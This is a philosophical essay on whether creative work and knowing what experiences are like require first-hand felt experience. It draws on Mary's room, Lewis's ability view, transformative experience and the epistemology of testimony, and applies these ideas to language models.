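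Psychologists can test whether people draw on remembered events when they think of something new. They could give one group brief practice in recalling an event in detail, give another group a task that involves no recall, and then ask everyone to think of unusual uses for common objects.

If the first group did better, the psychologists would have good reason to think that remembering had helped. But the practice would not have given anyone new experience relevant to the objects. At most, it would have got people into the habit of recalling specific episodes, such as the time they propped a door open with a brick. The second group would presumably think of some uses too, so even a clear result would not show whether anyone could think of uses without any recollection.

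Amnesia looks like a harder test. *Artificial intelligence and the internal processes of creativity* (Aru, 2024) connects creativity with the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and in simulating future events. Suppose patients with severe memory loss from hippocampal damage did much worse than healthy people on a test of creative thinking.

A poor result from patients with severe amnesia wouldn't establish that people can't create without experiences to draw on. The patients would have had experiences, and would probably not have lost everything they ever learned. Aru also thinks that creativity requires people to integrate diverse pieces of knowledge, which come from their education as well as their experiences. The damage might have impaired this ability, so a poor result could reflect difficulty combining knowledge as much as a lack of it. Their amnesia might also make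 such a test harder in other ways, for example by making it difficult to keep track of the answers already given.

Langland-Hassan describes a study in which Erik Guzik and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the verbal part of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used set of creativity tasks. The tasks included guessing the causes of an event, improving a product and listing other uses for an object. The researchers compared eight rounds of GPT-4's answers with those of 24 undergraduates. GPT-4's scores varied from round to round, but its best performance equalled or beat the best student's on fluency, flexibility and originality. The publisher does not make the questions public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised good answers.

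GPT-4 had no hippocampus and no memories of events it had lived through. People may well rely on such memories for tasks like these, but the tasks do not require them. This falls far short of refuting step 1, because nobody needs to know what anything feels like to list uses for a brick. A test that asked for an original account of hunger would be more relevant.

People can have an experience without being able to picture it later. Those with aphantasia can't form mental images at will. Adam Zeman and colleagues, who named the condition, found that it was associated with work in science and mathematics, while exceptionally vivid imagery was associated with creative professions. But the association is only a tendency. Glen Keane, the animator who created the heroine of Disney's *The Little Mermaid*, has said that he has no mind's eye. The philosopher Amy Kind, whom Langland-Hassan discusses,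 also allows for creativity without imagery. In her invented example, a character named Marisol solves a hard mathematical problem by an unusual route without picturing anything.

If a good animator like Keane can draw without picturing anything beforehand, then people can keep what they have seen in forms other than Hume's faint copies, and an artist can use past experience without reliving it. This mildly supports the idea that a maker need not feel what it uses at the time of use. But Keane has spent his life looking at things, so his case is not evidence about a maker that has never seen anything.

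### Ideas that arrive without conscious thought

Experience can supply the material for a new idea, and a person can also experience having the idea. Many discussions do not distinguish the two. A writer might build a story entirely from what she has read and still feel a thrill when the plot works. Another might draw on a terrible year of her life for a line that came to her fully formed while she was washing dishes.

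Aru, a computer scientist at the University of Tartu, writes mostly about the second matter. He cites Anna Abraham's proposal that a creative idea is one that is both novel and *satisfying*, and he lists other feelings that go with creative work, including the frustration of being stuck and the joy of finding a solution. Present AI systems, he argues, feel none of this. He also contrasts the many loops in the brain, which send activity back to earlier stages, with the one-way flow of signals through a language model. (The one-way flow is real, but a model also takes in each word it has just written before it produces the next, so when it works through a long draft it does return to its own earlier efforts.)

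Aru grants that the products of people and AI systems can be similar, so his account gives only limited support to step 1. If the products can match, feelings are not what makes them new. Satisfaction with a finished poem comes too late to be the source of anything in it. Feelings during the writing are more plausible sources, since a poet may start again out of frustration or keep a phrase because it pleases her. But a system could also start again or keep something in response to a signal that nobody feels. If the definition of creativity includes "satisfying", systems without feelings fail to qualify only because of that definition.

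The philosopher Bence Nanay goes further and locates creativity in the experience of having the idea. On his theory, as Fessenko summarises it in *Can Artificial Intelligence (Re)define Creativity?*, an idea is creative if it strikes the person who has it as something that had not been possible before, and they did not learn it from somebody else. Fessenko infers that an AI system would have to be conscious to be creative in this sense. That may be so, but the theory does not support the argument from experience, because it sets no condition on where the material for the idea came from. A lifelong recluse could satisfy it by combining two things she had read, if the result felt new to her.

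Langland-Hassan collects remarks from artists to show that creation often happens without consciousness. Neil Young says he stops writing as soon as he catches himself thinking, and starts again when an idea comes "out of nowhere". Paul Simon says if he consciously makes up a song, all he gets is what he saw on television or read in the paper. The record producer Rick Rubin advises artists to find ways to reach their subconscious, which he calls an abundant reservoir.

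Artists can't observe a process that they say is hidden from them, so these remarks are better evidence about what it lacks than about what it contains. Even so, the remarks make it hard to hold that each creative step must be felt as it happens. They are compatible with Nanay's theory, because he allows for "passive" creativity, in which ideas come without any plan, and an idea can still strike its owner as new when it arrives. They are also compatible with Step 1, since the ideas that come to Young and Simon this way presumably draw partly on their lives. Simon's remark even supports the critics of AI. The material he gets by deliberate effort is second-hand and, he says, predictable, and a language model has little but second-hand material to work with.

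AlphaGo began with records of human games, so Rubin is wrong to think it found a move that no expert would have played because it had learned the game from scratch, free of three thousand years of tradition. His explanation does fit its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone, got all its ideas about Go from the experience of playing against itself, and became stronger than the original.

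### Whether experience is necessary or only helpful

No study of people, however well designed, can have a control group without experience, because everyone who takes part has lived. Researchers can get people to remember more, or find people who remember less, and see how their ideas differ. This can show how people come up with ideas, and if Aru is right about memory, researchers should find that remembered experience helps. It cannot show whether something built differently could come up with ideas without experience.

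Machines are the nearest thing to the missing group. As far as anyone can tell, AlphaGo Zero had no felt experience, and it had no one's account of how to play, but Go is not about any part of life. EMI and GPT-4 produced new things, but they drew on a great deal of human material, much of it from people who had felt what they put into their work. None of these systems shows that a moving and original work about hunger could come from a world where no one had ever been hungry, and it is hard to see how one could, except by luck.

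Felt experience is therefore necessary at some point, but the evidence doesn't show that it has to be the maker's own. Fessenko reports Margaret Boden's view that creators such as Mozart, Darwin and Shakespeare could do what they did because they knew their subjects extremely well. If knowing a subject well is what counts, someone who has always had enough to eat could write well about hunger, provided they can learn what it is like from people who have gone hungry.

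## Describing an experience and knowing what it is like

People who have gone hungry can tell others many true things about hunger, but it is less clear whether they can convey how it feels. Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for people who have never been to war, including young people thinking of enlisting and politicians deciding whether to send them. Marlantes experienced combat, knows what it is like, describes it, and presumably hopes to evoke some of it in his readers. Step 2 of the argument from experience concerns only one of these, knowing what it is like. Even if accounts can't give anyone that knowledge, a person who lacks it might still be able to describe combat correctly or evoke it in others.

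### Having, knowing, describing and evoking

A soldier who loses all memory of his only battle has experienced combat but no longer knows what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, an entry on the felt qualities of experiences, reports a similar example from the philosopher Michael Tye, in which someone sees red for the first time but is too distracted to notice. Tye holds that she still doesn't know what seeing red is like. Many veterans know what combat is like but can't describe it, or would rather not.

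People can describe combat without having been in it. Yuri Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (2018) discusses Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has never gone to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans about their experiences. She can probably describe some aspects of combat more accurately than most veterans can, because she knows how much their experiences differ.

Something can evoke an experience without describing it or knowing what it is like. For some veterans, the sound of a car backfiring can instantly bring back combat. Evoking combat is harder for a writer whose readers have never been in it, because they have no memories of it to trigger.

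### Russell's distinction and Nagel's bat

In 1911 Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge by acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing, from knowledge by description, which is knowing it as whatever fits certain words. A man with a toothache is acquainted with his pain, while his dentist knows it as the pain caused by the cracked molar. Russell thought description was valuable mainly because it lets people know about things beyond their private experience. But he also thought that people can understand a statement only if they are acquainted with everything it is ultimately about, so description has to start from some acquaintance. This resembles Hume's copy principle, applied to sentences.

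Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that people could know every objective fact about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like to perceive with it. In a passage that Amy Kind quotes in *What Imagination Teaches* (2018), Nagel considers imagining that he has webbed arms, catches insects in his mouth and spends the day hanging upside down in an attic. He would learn only "what it would be like for me to behave as a bat behaves". He wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought his own experience was too limited for him to imagine that.

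A novelist can misjudge people in the same way. If she imagines herself in a trench, she may find out how she would feel there, but she needs to know how a nineteen-year-old conscript felt.

### What Mary learns

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson invented Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen colour. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the science of vision through a black-and-white television, and she knows everything physical about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and call them red. Jackson's argument concerns what happens when she leaves the room and sees something red for herself.

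1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
2. There is some information about human colour vision that she doesn't have before her release.
3. So not all information is physical.

Jackson used Mary's story to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The argument from experience depends only on the weaker claim that all her lessons left Mary ignorant of what seeing red is like. In a survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, 82% of respondents said that Mary would not know what it is like to see red while she was in the room. Daniel Dennett, one of the few philosophers who disagree, thinks that someone who knew *everything* physical about colour could not be fooled on her release by a banana painted blue.

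Jackson later gave up the conclusion. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he attributes the intuition behind it to how quickly and easily the senses deliver a kind of information that people normally have to piece together. He also says it was always a mistake to think that nobody could know what seeing red is like without having seen it, because "false 'memory' traces are enough". If a surgeon could give a civilian a veteran's memories, the civilian would know what combat is like. So step 2 is, strictly speaking, wrong to say that *only* having the experience gives the knowledge. But this exception depends on surgery, so it doesn't apply to someone who only reads about combat.

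Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains, and their answers have different consequences for writers. Suppose a historian who has never been near a battle sets out to write about combat.

On Jackson's original view, Mary learns a *new fact*. The historian would then be missing a fact about combat, and her description would be incomplete however long she worked. But then it is puzzling that nobody can tell her this fact. In *Communicating your point of view* (2021), Paul Faulkner points out that people often learn facts they only half understand. A patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh can learn from his doctor that it is in his ankle, even though he has a poor grasp of what arthritis is. By the same reasoning, the historian could learn the missing fact from a veteran and put it in her book without fully understanding it.

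David Lewis thought that Mary gains *abilities*. His example in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis, 1983) is Vegemite, the yeast spread. Someone who has tasted it can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. "Lessons cannot impart these abilities", Lewis wrote, any more than lessons alone can teach someone to ride a bicycle. In *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988), he listed the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience. Laurence Nemirow, who proposed the idea first, thought that imagining was enough.

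Lewis compared people to a machine with two parts. One part stores what it is told and reasons about it. The other makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. The machine might have a full description of a pattern but no template for it, because it may be unable to turn descriptions into templates. Lewis said the machine would then lack an ability but not information.

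If Lewis is right, the historian may know as much about combat as any veteran, but she can't catch a mistake in her draft by comparing it with her own memories, as a veteran can. She has to compare it with other written accounts. A careful historian would also show her draft to veterans.

The philosopher Earl Conee raises two good objections to Lewis's view. In the first, he imagines a Mary who can't visualise anything. While she stares at her first tomato, she surely knows what seeing red is like, but she can't imagine it. In the second, Martha is very good at visualising shades that lie between ones she has seen. Somebody tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy red and fire red, two shades she knows. She can now imagine cherry red, but Conee says she doesn't know what it is like until she does so. Martha is in much the same position as Hume's man with the missing shade of blue,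 except that she needed someone to tell her where the shade was. Her case is also a problem for step 2, because a single sentence of testimony, added to what she had already seen, enables her to learn what an unfamiliar experience is like with a moment's effort.

Most physicalists now prefer to say that Mary gains a *new concept* of a fact she already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John, who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam and still believe that he himself is in Venice. When he realises his mistake, he learns no new fact but knows an old one in a new way. Likewise, Mary already knew all about experiences of red, and having had one gives her a new way to think about them. On this view, the historian could state every fact about combat that a veteran could, in the same words, but would think of those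 facts differently.

Conee's own answer is that Mary gains *acquaintance*, which he, much like Russell, takes to be a kind of knowledge separate from both facts and skills. It requires only having an experience and noticing it. On this view, the historian lacks acquaintance with combat, and no amount of information can make up for that. Her lack of acquaintance is hard to deny, but it is unclear how having it would help her prose.

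Only the new-fact view implies that there are facts the historian couldn't write down. Whatever its faults as an analysis of knowledge, the ability view is probably the most useful for thinking about writers, because it explains what having an experience enables a writer to do.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that many people are in the position Mary was in. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like before having it, and personally transformative if it changes what a person most cares about. Tasting durian, a fruit with a notoriously strange flavour, is epistemically transformative. According to Paul, having a first child is both, and so is going to war. She concludes that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by working out what it would be like for them, because they can't know this beforehand.

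For truly new kinds of experience, Paul writes, "stories, testimony, and theories aren't enough". She goes further and says that a man who has always lived in a rich Western country cannot know what it is like to be an impoverished woman in Ethiopia, and that she cannot know what it is like to be him if she has never left her village. If this is right, most novelists are guessing when they describe the inner life of someone very unlike themselves.

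Cath suspects that Paul's argument about parenthood uses "know what it is like" in two senses. It is trivially true that nobody has a parent's first-hand knowledge before becoming a parent. But a woman may need only partial knowledge to estimate roughly how much she would like being a parent, and she could get that from looking after younger brothers, babysitting and talking to her friends. Paul needs a single sense in which the knowledge is both impossible to get beforehand and necessary for the estimate, and Cath doubts there is one. A novelist could make the same reply, because she doesn't need to know everything about parenthood to write a convincing mother.

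### Why people are both pessimistic and optimistic

People are inconsistent about whether anyone can share this kind of knowledge. They often say, in conversation and in pop songs, that you can't know what something is like until it happens to you. Yet they also write and read many books, articles and blog posts meant to explain what something is like. In 2015, after crowds had racially abused the Australian footballer Adam Goodes, the journalist Stan Grant wrote an article telling non-Indigenous readers what such abuse is like for Indigenous Australians. He evidently thought they could learn something from it.

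Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024) traces the conflict to two principles that both seem right. The *experience condition* says that a person knows what something is like only if she has experienced it. The *answer condition* says that she knows what it is like only if she knows an answer to the question "What is it like?" People can usually pass on answers. If Sarah tells Sam that the play starts at eight, Sam knows when it starts without having seen it. If knowing what war is like also means knowing an answer, Marlantes should be able to tell his readers that answer, and it is hard to see why they would have to go to war as well.

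Cath's solution starts from why people care who knows what. Often they want someone who can do a job, not someone who can give them information. He gives the example of James, who knows that a certain bookshop is on Flinders Street in Melbourne but couldn't find it if he were in the middle of the city. Anyone lost there with James would say that he doesn't know where the shop is. Similarly, a head chef choosing someone to run the kitchen while she is on holiday wants a cook who can recognise when a dish has too much salt and can imagine what more umami would do to it. She already knows these things, so she isn't hoping to learn them from the cook.

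Cath argues that when people say someone knows what an experience is like, they usually mean that she has a true answer *and* has it in a way that gives her Lewis's abilities. This explains the pessimism, because merely hearing about durian won't let anyone imagine its taste. It also explains why the experience condition seems so obvious, since having an experience is normally the best way to get those abilities and often the only practical one. But it is the abilities that matter, however the person got them. The chef would have no reason to turn down a cook who had somehow acquired a perfect palate without ever eating. If novelists are like cooks in this respect, a writer's past is good evidence of her abilities without being their source.

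Cath thinks the optimism is also right, because this knowledge comes in degrees. Someone who has been to war has gold knowledge of what it is like. Someone who has only read Marlantes and Sherman has bronze knowledge, which consists of true answers that don't draw on any feeling of her own. Silver knowledge belongs to someone who hasn't been to war but has had relevantly similar experiences, such as an ambulance officer who has dealt with terrible injuries and with people in shock. When she reads about war, she can think of a particular night at work and recognise that part of war must feel like *this*. The books can't give her the feeling of war, but she can learn from them which of her own feelings resemble it, and where the resemblance stops.

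Knowledge also varies within each grade. A reader who has learned about soldiers' elation and comradeship, as well as their guilt and shame, knows more about what war is like than one who has learned only about the guilt and shame. Gold is also not always better than silver. Someone who can't form mental images may have looked around a room many times and still be worse at imagining how it looks than someone with a vivid imagination who has only seen a photograph of it.

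Faulkner rejects the bronze grade. He argues that knowing what an experience is like belongs essentially to a point of view. A physicist can in principle set out her reasons for believing an equation so that someone else can follow them and know it at first hand. A veteran can't do this with combat, because putting his reasons into words anyone can use turns them into a description that leaves out the point of view. So nobody can acquire the knowledge just by taking his word for it. But Faulkner also thinks a listener with enough imaginative resources can sometimes take up the speaker's point of view, and then she knows what the speaker knows, not an inferior version of it.

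The dispute about bronze looks partly verbal. Cath and Faulkner agree that someone who has only read about war may know many truths about how it feels without being able to imagine it, but they disagree about whether to call this a low grade of knowing what it is like. They also agree that getting beyond this state requires an imagination with material to draw on.

### Building up an unfamiliar experience

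Kind describes such an imagination as working by *imaginative scaffolding*, which means starting from experiences one has had and adding, subtracting and modifying until one reaches an experience one has not had. Someone choosing a sofa for a newly painted living room pictures each sofa in the shop against the new walls, though she has never seen them together. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can work out roughly what a hike to an oasis will be like. Kind takes the idea from Nagel, who mentioned the same three operations but denied that they could show him what it is like to be a bat. Lewis had said that people can imagine an experience because they know what it is like, but Kind argues that people sometimes come to know what an experience is like by imagining it.

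She also presses Paul on what makes an experience new. Climbers say that Mount Everest changes your life. But a climber who has already been up Kilimanjaro, used ice axes and oxygen masks and pushed herself to her limit knows what dangerous, exhausting climbs are like. Only climbing Everest in particular is new to her, and if kinds of experience are that narrow, every strawberry is a new kind of experience too, which Paul doesn't want to say. Most of what novelists write about seems closer to Everest than to durian, because war, grief and parenthood have many parts, and almost everyone has experienced some of them.

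Seeing red may have no parts. Cath and Kind both consider the possibility that some simple sensations are "atomic" and so can't be built from other experiences. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when someone lacks a whole sense, as in Paul's example of a blind saxophonist who must decide whether to have an operation that would let him see. Mary's case is the most famous support for step 2, but it is a misleading guide to literature because it involves a kind of simple sensation she has never come close to having, and few novels depend on conveying such a sensation to a reader who has never had it.

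Scaffolding can also go badly wrong. Cath gives the example of Marama, who enjoys caving and may assume that Bill enjoys it too, not knowing that he has claustrophobia. In 2017 some Australian chief executives put on virtual-reality headsets at a charity event to get a glimpse of homelessness. Critics pointed out that the executives knew the simulation would soon be over and could stop it whenever they liked. Familiar parts can also combine in unexpected ways. Cath has never eaten a kiwifruit while walking down a familiar road elated, but he thinks he can imagine it because he knows how elation changes the experience of walking. He doubts he can imagine doing it on psychedelic drugs, which he has never taken.

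Bill could have corrected Marama in one sentence. People can learn from an account that an experience differs from what they would expect, even when the account can't make them feel the difference, so imagination and testimony each make up for some of what the other lacks. In the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin's variant of Mary's story, Marianna leaves her black-and-white room for one full of abstract paintings and coloured furniture. She now knows red, blue, green and yellow by sight, but she doesn't know which of them is the colour of the sky, and she may guess red. Having had the right feeling isn't enough, because one also has to know that it is the feeling other people have in that situation.

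### A maker that has felt nothing

If Cath and Kind are even roughly right, step 2 is too strong. A person can come to know partly, and sometimes quite well, what an experience is like without having had it, by combining other people's accounts with related experiences of her own. A defender of the argument from experience can retreat to the weaker claim that people can learn what an experience is like from accounts only if they have felt something similar. This also answers the earlier question of how much experience a war novelist needs. On this view, she needs enough to recognise the parts of the experience she describes, and she can learn from accounts how they fit together.

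The weaker claim doesn't rule out human novelists, but it does rule out a maker with no phenomenal experience of any kind, which would have no experience to add to, subtract from or modify. It could learn from accounts that grief is heavier than disappointment and comes in waves, but it would know heaviness and waves only from other accounts. On Cath's view it would have bronze knowledge at best, and on Faulkner's it would not know what anything is like. Reading more would improve its bronze knowledge but would not give it silver knowledge.

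If, as Lewis held, knowing what an experience is like is nothing more than having certain abilities, then such a maker might have some of this knowledge if it could recognise and re-create its own states. Lewis's machine with templates already has a simple form of one of these abilities. He was also a functionalist, meaning he thought a state is pain because of the causal role it plays, so he would add that if the maker's states played that role, they were pain. Cath requires more for imagining an experience. The imagining must share some of the felt qualities of the original, which is impossible for a maker with no felt qualities.

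### Whether evoking an experience requires knowing it

In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl described a Martian studying human beings. The Martian feels no compassion or piety, but he can predict everything people will do, including every word they will say at an armistice commemoration. Suppose one of the mourners will write a poem that night about her dead son. The Martian could write the same poem that afternoon, word for word. Readers would find his version just as moving as hers, at least until they learned who had written it, but he would have no idea what grief is like.

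A writer doesn't strictly need to know what an experience is like to evoke it. Readers supply the feeling, and the writer only has to find words that prompt it. A widow who finds an old shopping list in her husband's handwriting may feel her loss all over again, although he felt no grief when he wrote it.

The Martian's poem could fairly be called the mourner's, because it has her outlook and without her grief there would have been nothing to predict. But he could also produce a poem without her, by running through millions of possible poems, predicting how readers would respond to each, and choosing one that no mourner would ever have written. That poem would be new and not copied from anyone, though it would still depend on the readers' felt experience.

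No actual writer can predict readers that well. A poet who has grieved can more easily test a line by reading it back and noticing when it is false, while someone who hasn't grieved has to find bereaved people and watch their faces. Knowing what an experience is like therefore helps a writer evoke it, but it doesn't guarantee good writing, since a grieving person can write a sincere but terrible poem. Readers who have had the experience can also catch a writer's mistakes afterward. But if a writer who has never seen combat describes it wrongly, the passage can still thrill a reader who hasn't seen combat either, and neither of them will notice the error until a veteran reads it.

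## What can be known at second hand

Much of what a war novelist needs to know is fact rather than feeling, such as how far a battalion could march in a day, what the soldiers ate and which bridge fell first. Unless she was there, she has to learn these facts from other people. Most readers would say that she can still know them perfectly well. If those readers are wrong, AI systems and people both know even less than the argument from experience implies.

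### Locke, Hume and Reid

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke wrote that having other men's opinions floating in our brains makes us "not one jot the more knowing", even if they happen to be true. He compared borrowed knowledge to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the receiver tries to use it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that Locke, like Plato, thought testimony inferior because the hearer doesn't check the report for herself but depends on the reliability and sincerity of someone else, often a stranger.

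By Locke's standard, people know very little. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady pointed out that many people have never seen a baby born, and that most have not examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations behind their belief that the stars are far away. People know even their own date of birth only by hearsay. Locke's remark is more convincing about reasoning than about facts like these, because someone who can repeat a theorem but can't follow the proof does seem to have what he called fairy money.

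David Hume had a higher opinion of testimony. He wrote that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. But he insisted that it is reasoning, and that people trust reports only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* spells out the inference. A man tells me that the bridge fell on Tuesday. People like him have generally been right about such things, so the bridge probably did fall on Tuesday.

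In 1764 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued against the view that people learn from experience to trust what others say. He observed that small children believe almost anything and become more careful as they get older. If trust came from experience, it would grow with age, and small children would be the hardest people to fool. Reid concluded that nature makes people trust one another before they can reason about it, and he thought they were right to do so.

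### Whether hearers need reasons

Hume's modern followers are called reductionists because they think the justification for believing testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. They require a hearer to have positive reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, and these reasons must not rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists side with Reid and treat testimony as a basic source of knowledge, like eyesight. They think a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has reason to doubt it.

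The most ambitious reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable, which is very hard to get. As the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, a hearer who wants to check what Alice says may need to ask Bill, and then Carly to check Bill, until she either gets back to Alice or runs out of people. She also doesn't have time to check a fair sample of claims about history, medicine and biology herself. Even if she did, the average reliability might not be very informative, since most people are reliable about which music they like and much less reliable about politics.

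In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) defends a more modest reductionism. She agrees that infants acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting people, so nobody can later justify the whole of it without relying on testimony. But she thinks a hearer doesn't need such a justification, only evidence that this speaker can be trusted on this occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, for example, the hearer may have visited him often enough to know that he tells the truth about his pets. Fricker calls the opposing view, that hearers may presume any speaker to be trustworthy, "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

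Both sides have cases that are hard to explain. A three-year-old has hardly any evidence about her parents' reliability, and a tourist has none about the stranger who tells him that his hotel is three blocks away, yet both seem to learn from what they are told. On the other hand, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook that appears to say, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no reason to doubt this, but no reason to believe it either, and for all she knows the aliens' language only looks like English. Some philosophers therefore compromise by requiring reasons from adults but not from small children.

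Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about when it is reasonable to believe a speaker, but they agree that people can gain knowledge this way, so their debate does little to support Locke.

### Whether the speaker has to know

In *Second-Hand Knowledge* (2006), Fricker argues that a hearer who trusts a speaker comes to know something only if the speaker knows it. The speaker may have heard it from someone else, but that person must have known it too, so every chain of telling must start with someone who knew it another way, such as by seeing it or working it out. This explains why a reader can't come to know a claim from two guidebooks that copied it from each other. In *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (2019), Graham and Bachman compare a speaker who doesn't know to a friend who offers to pay your bar bill but has no money either.

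Luzzi (2016), in *Is Testimonial Knowledge Second-Hand Knowledge?*, makes four objections to Fricker's view. He says that she dismisses one of the main challenges to it only by misrepresenting the challenge, that her account of trust undermines a distinction she wants to draw, and that what she means by trust is not what people ordinarily mean. His last objection, probably the most damaging, is that rival views can explain the same facts about testimony, so her reasons don't favor her view over the others. People who know what they are talking about are usually also reliable, so it is hard to tell from ordinary cases whether a hearer needs the speaker to be knowledgeable or reliable.

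Lackey's best-known counterexample is about Stella, a devout creationist who teaches nine-year-olds. She accepts that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. So she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, and most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. But her pupils believe it on her word, and it seems clear that they know it.

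Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* reports Paul Faulkner's reply that Stella merely passes on what others know. The biologists behind her library books believe in evolution, so the chain starts with knowledge even though Stella lacks it. Peter Graham then offered an example without the biologists. Mr Jones, another creationist teacher, finds a fossil on a school trip. Using what he has learned about the fossil record, he correctly infers that the animal lived on that spot millions of years ago, and he tells the children so. He doesn't believe it himself, because he thinks the Earth is much younger, so the children, if anyone, are the first to know this particular fact.

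Tyler Burge replied that the knowledge is still there but spread among different people, who each know part of it. Carter and Nickel offer a harder case. Three religious physicists set out to show that a particle doesn't exist. One of them observes it, the other two repeat the experiment and get the same result, and a leading journal publishes the finding, although none of the three believes it. Stella then teaches the finding to her physics class.

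Fricker argues from the nature of telling, which she describes in *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015) as an act in which a speaker offers her word to an audience. Someone who takes that word is committed to thinking that the speaker knows, and only a speaker who does know can properly offer it. On this account, Stella's pupils would have some grounds for complaint if they found out what she really thought, even though everything she taught them was true. Fricker can allow that they learn about evolution in another way, for instance by relying on the school to teach only what the evidence supports, but then they are not simply taking Stella's word. Lackey replies in *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015) that the speaker's reliability is what matters.

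Lackey is probably right about the pupils. It would be strange to tell a child who learned about human evolution from an excellent lesson that her teacher's private faith keeps her from knowing it. But in each of these examples, someone had looked at the evidence. Mr Jones saw the fossil, and the physicists saw the particle's traces. The examples suggest that knowledge can pass through someone who doesn't believe it, but they give no reason to think the chain can start without a witness. If so, a language model that believes nothing could still pass on a witness's knowledge to a reader, though it could not replace the witness.

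### Understanding and beauty

Being told something seems to work less well for understanding than for facts. Lackey has also argued that an expert should not assert something in her own field if her knowledge of it is entirely second-hand. For example, a specialist might give a patient a diagnosis that she heard from a colleague in one sentence, without having seen any of the results. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reply that scientists divide up their work and so have to make such assertions all the time. That is a good point about science, but the patient would be uneasy because she wants to know the reasons for the diagnosis and the specialist can't give them.

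Alison Hills, who co-wrote that reply, has written elsewhere about what the specialist lacks, which is an understanding of why something is so. She takes this understanding to be a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons and do the same in a new but similar case. Hills is mostly interested in morality. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trustworthy friend said so may know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why, and she won't know whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too.

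Testimony can still help people understand things. A good teacher gives reasons as well as conclusions, and pupils who work through enough examples usually begin to see the point. But they have to see it for themselves. Locke was right about this in his remark about fairy money, where he complained that borrowed opinions are no use when the borrower needs them.

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim made a stronger claim about beauty, which he called the acquaintance principle. It holds that judgments of aesthetic value must be based on first-hand experience of the object and that one person can't pass them on to another, except within very narrow limits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend's word is enough to justify someone in believing that a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that it justifies her in believing that the mural on the truck is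 beautiful. She would sound odd if she told other people, "It's a beautiful mural, though I've never seen it."

Critics of the principle point out that it seems reasonable to believe the paintings of Apelles, the most admired painter of ancient Greece, were beautiful, though no one alive has seen them. People also choose films and holidays based on what others say about them, which would be foolish if those reports gave them no reason to expect anything good. Aaron Meskin suggests that the real trouble with aesthetic testimony is that much of it is unreliable, partly because of fashion and snobbery. Malcolm Budd thinks that a person can learn from others that a work is beautiful but can't appreciate its beauty without encountering it. The critics seem to be right about knowledge, and Budd's version keeps the plausible part of the principle.

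Understanding and taste matter more to a writer than most facts do, because she needs them where nobody has reported anything. A novelist can look up what soldiers ate, but to work out how a quartermaster she invented would behave when the flour ran out, she has to understand why real quartermasters behaved as they did. She also has to use her own taste to judge a line she has just written. Other people's opinions of other lines may have trained her ear, but no critic has assessed this one, so she has no testimony to rely on even if the acquaintance principle is false.

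A language model can do more than repeat verdicts, because the preferences it learns from human ratings also affect sentences nobody has rated. Learning this way is more like an apprenticeship than like believing a critic. The preferences are borrowed, but many people's taste begins that way. This doesn't settle whether the model appreciates anything in Budd's sense, since appreciation presumably involves phenomenal experience.

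### Whether training counts as being told

Nobody tells a language model anything during training in the way Fricker describes. Hardly any of the people who wrote the training text were offering their word to a neural network. But this alone doesn't settle the matter. A historian who reads a private diary is not its intended audience, and Lackey's broad definition of testimony, in her survey *Testimonial knowledge*, covers acts that somebody merely *takes* to convey information. The historian takes the diary that way. She understands that a particular man wrote it, considers whether he had reason to lie and decides whether to believe him.

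Graham's *Testimonial Knowledge* (2016) sets three conditions for a belief based on testimony. The testimony must cause the belief, the hearer must form it by representing a speaker as asserting it, and she must depend on the source, not her own background knowledge, for its truth. Training meets the first condition, because what people wrote shaped the numbers in the network. It also meets the third, since a model trained only on text depends on its sources, perhaps too much, and has no observations of its own to fall back on. But training seems to fail the second condition, because it treats a witness statement, a limerick and a false alibi alike, as text whose next word the network should have predicted.

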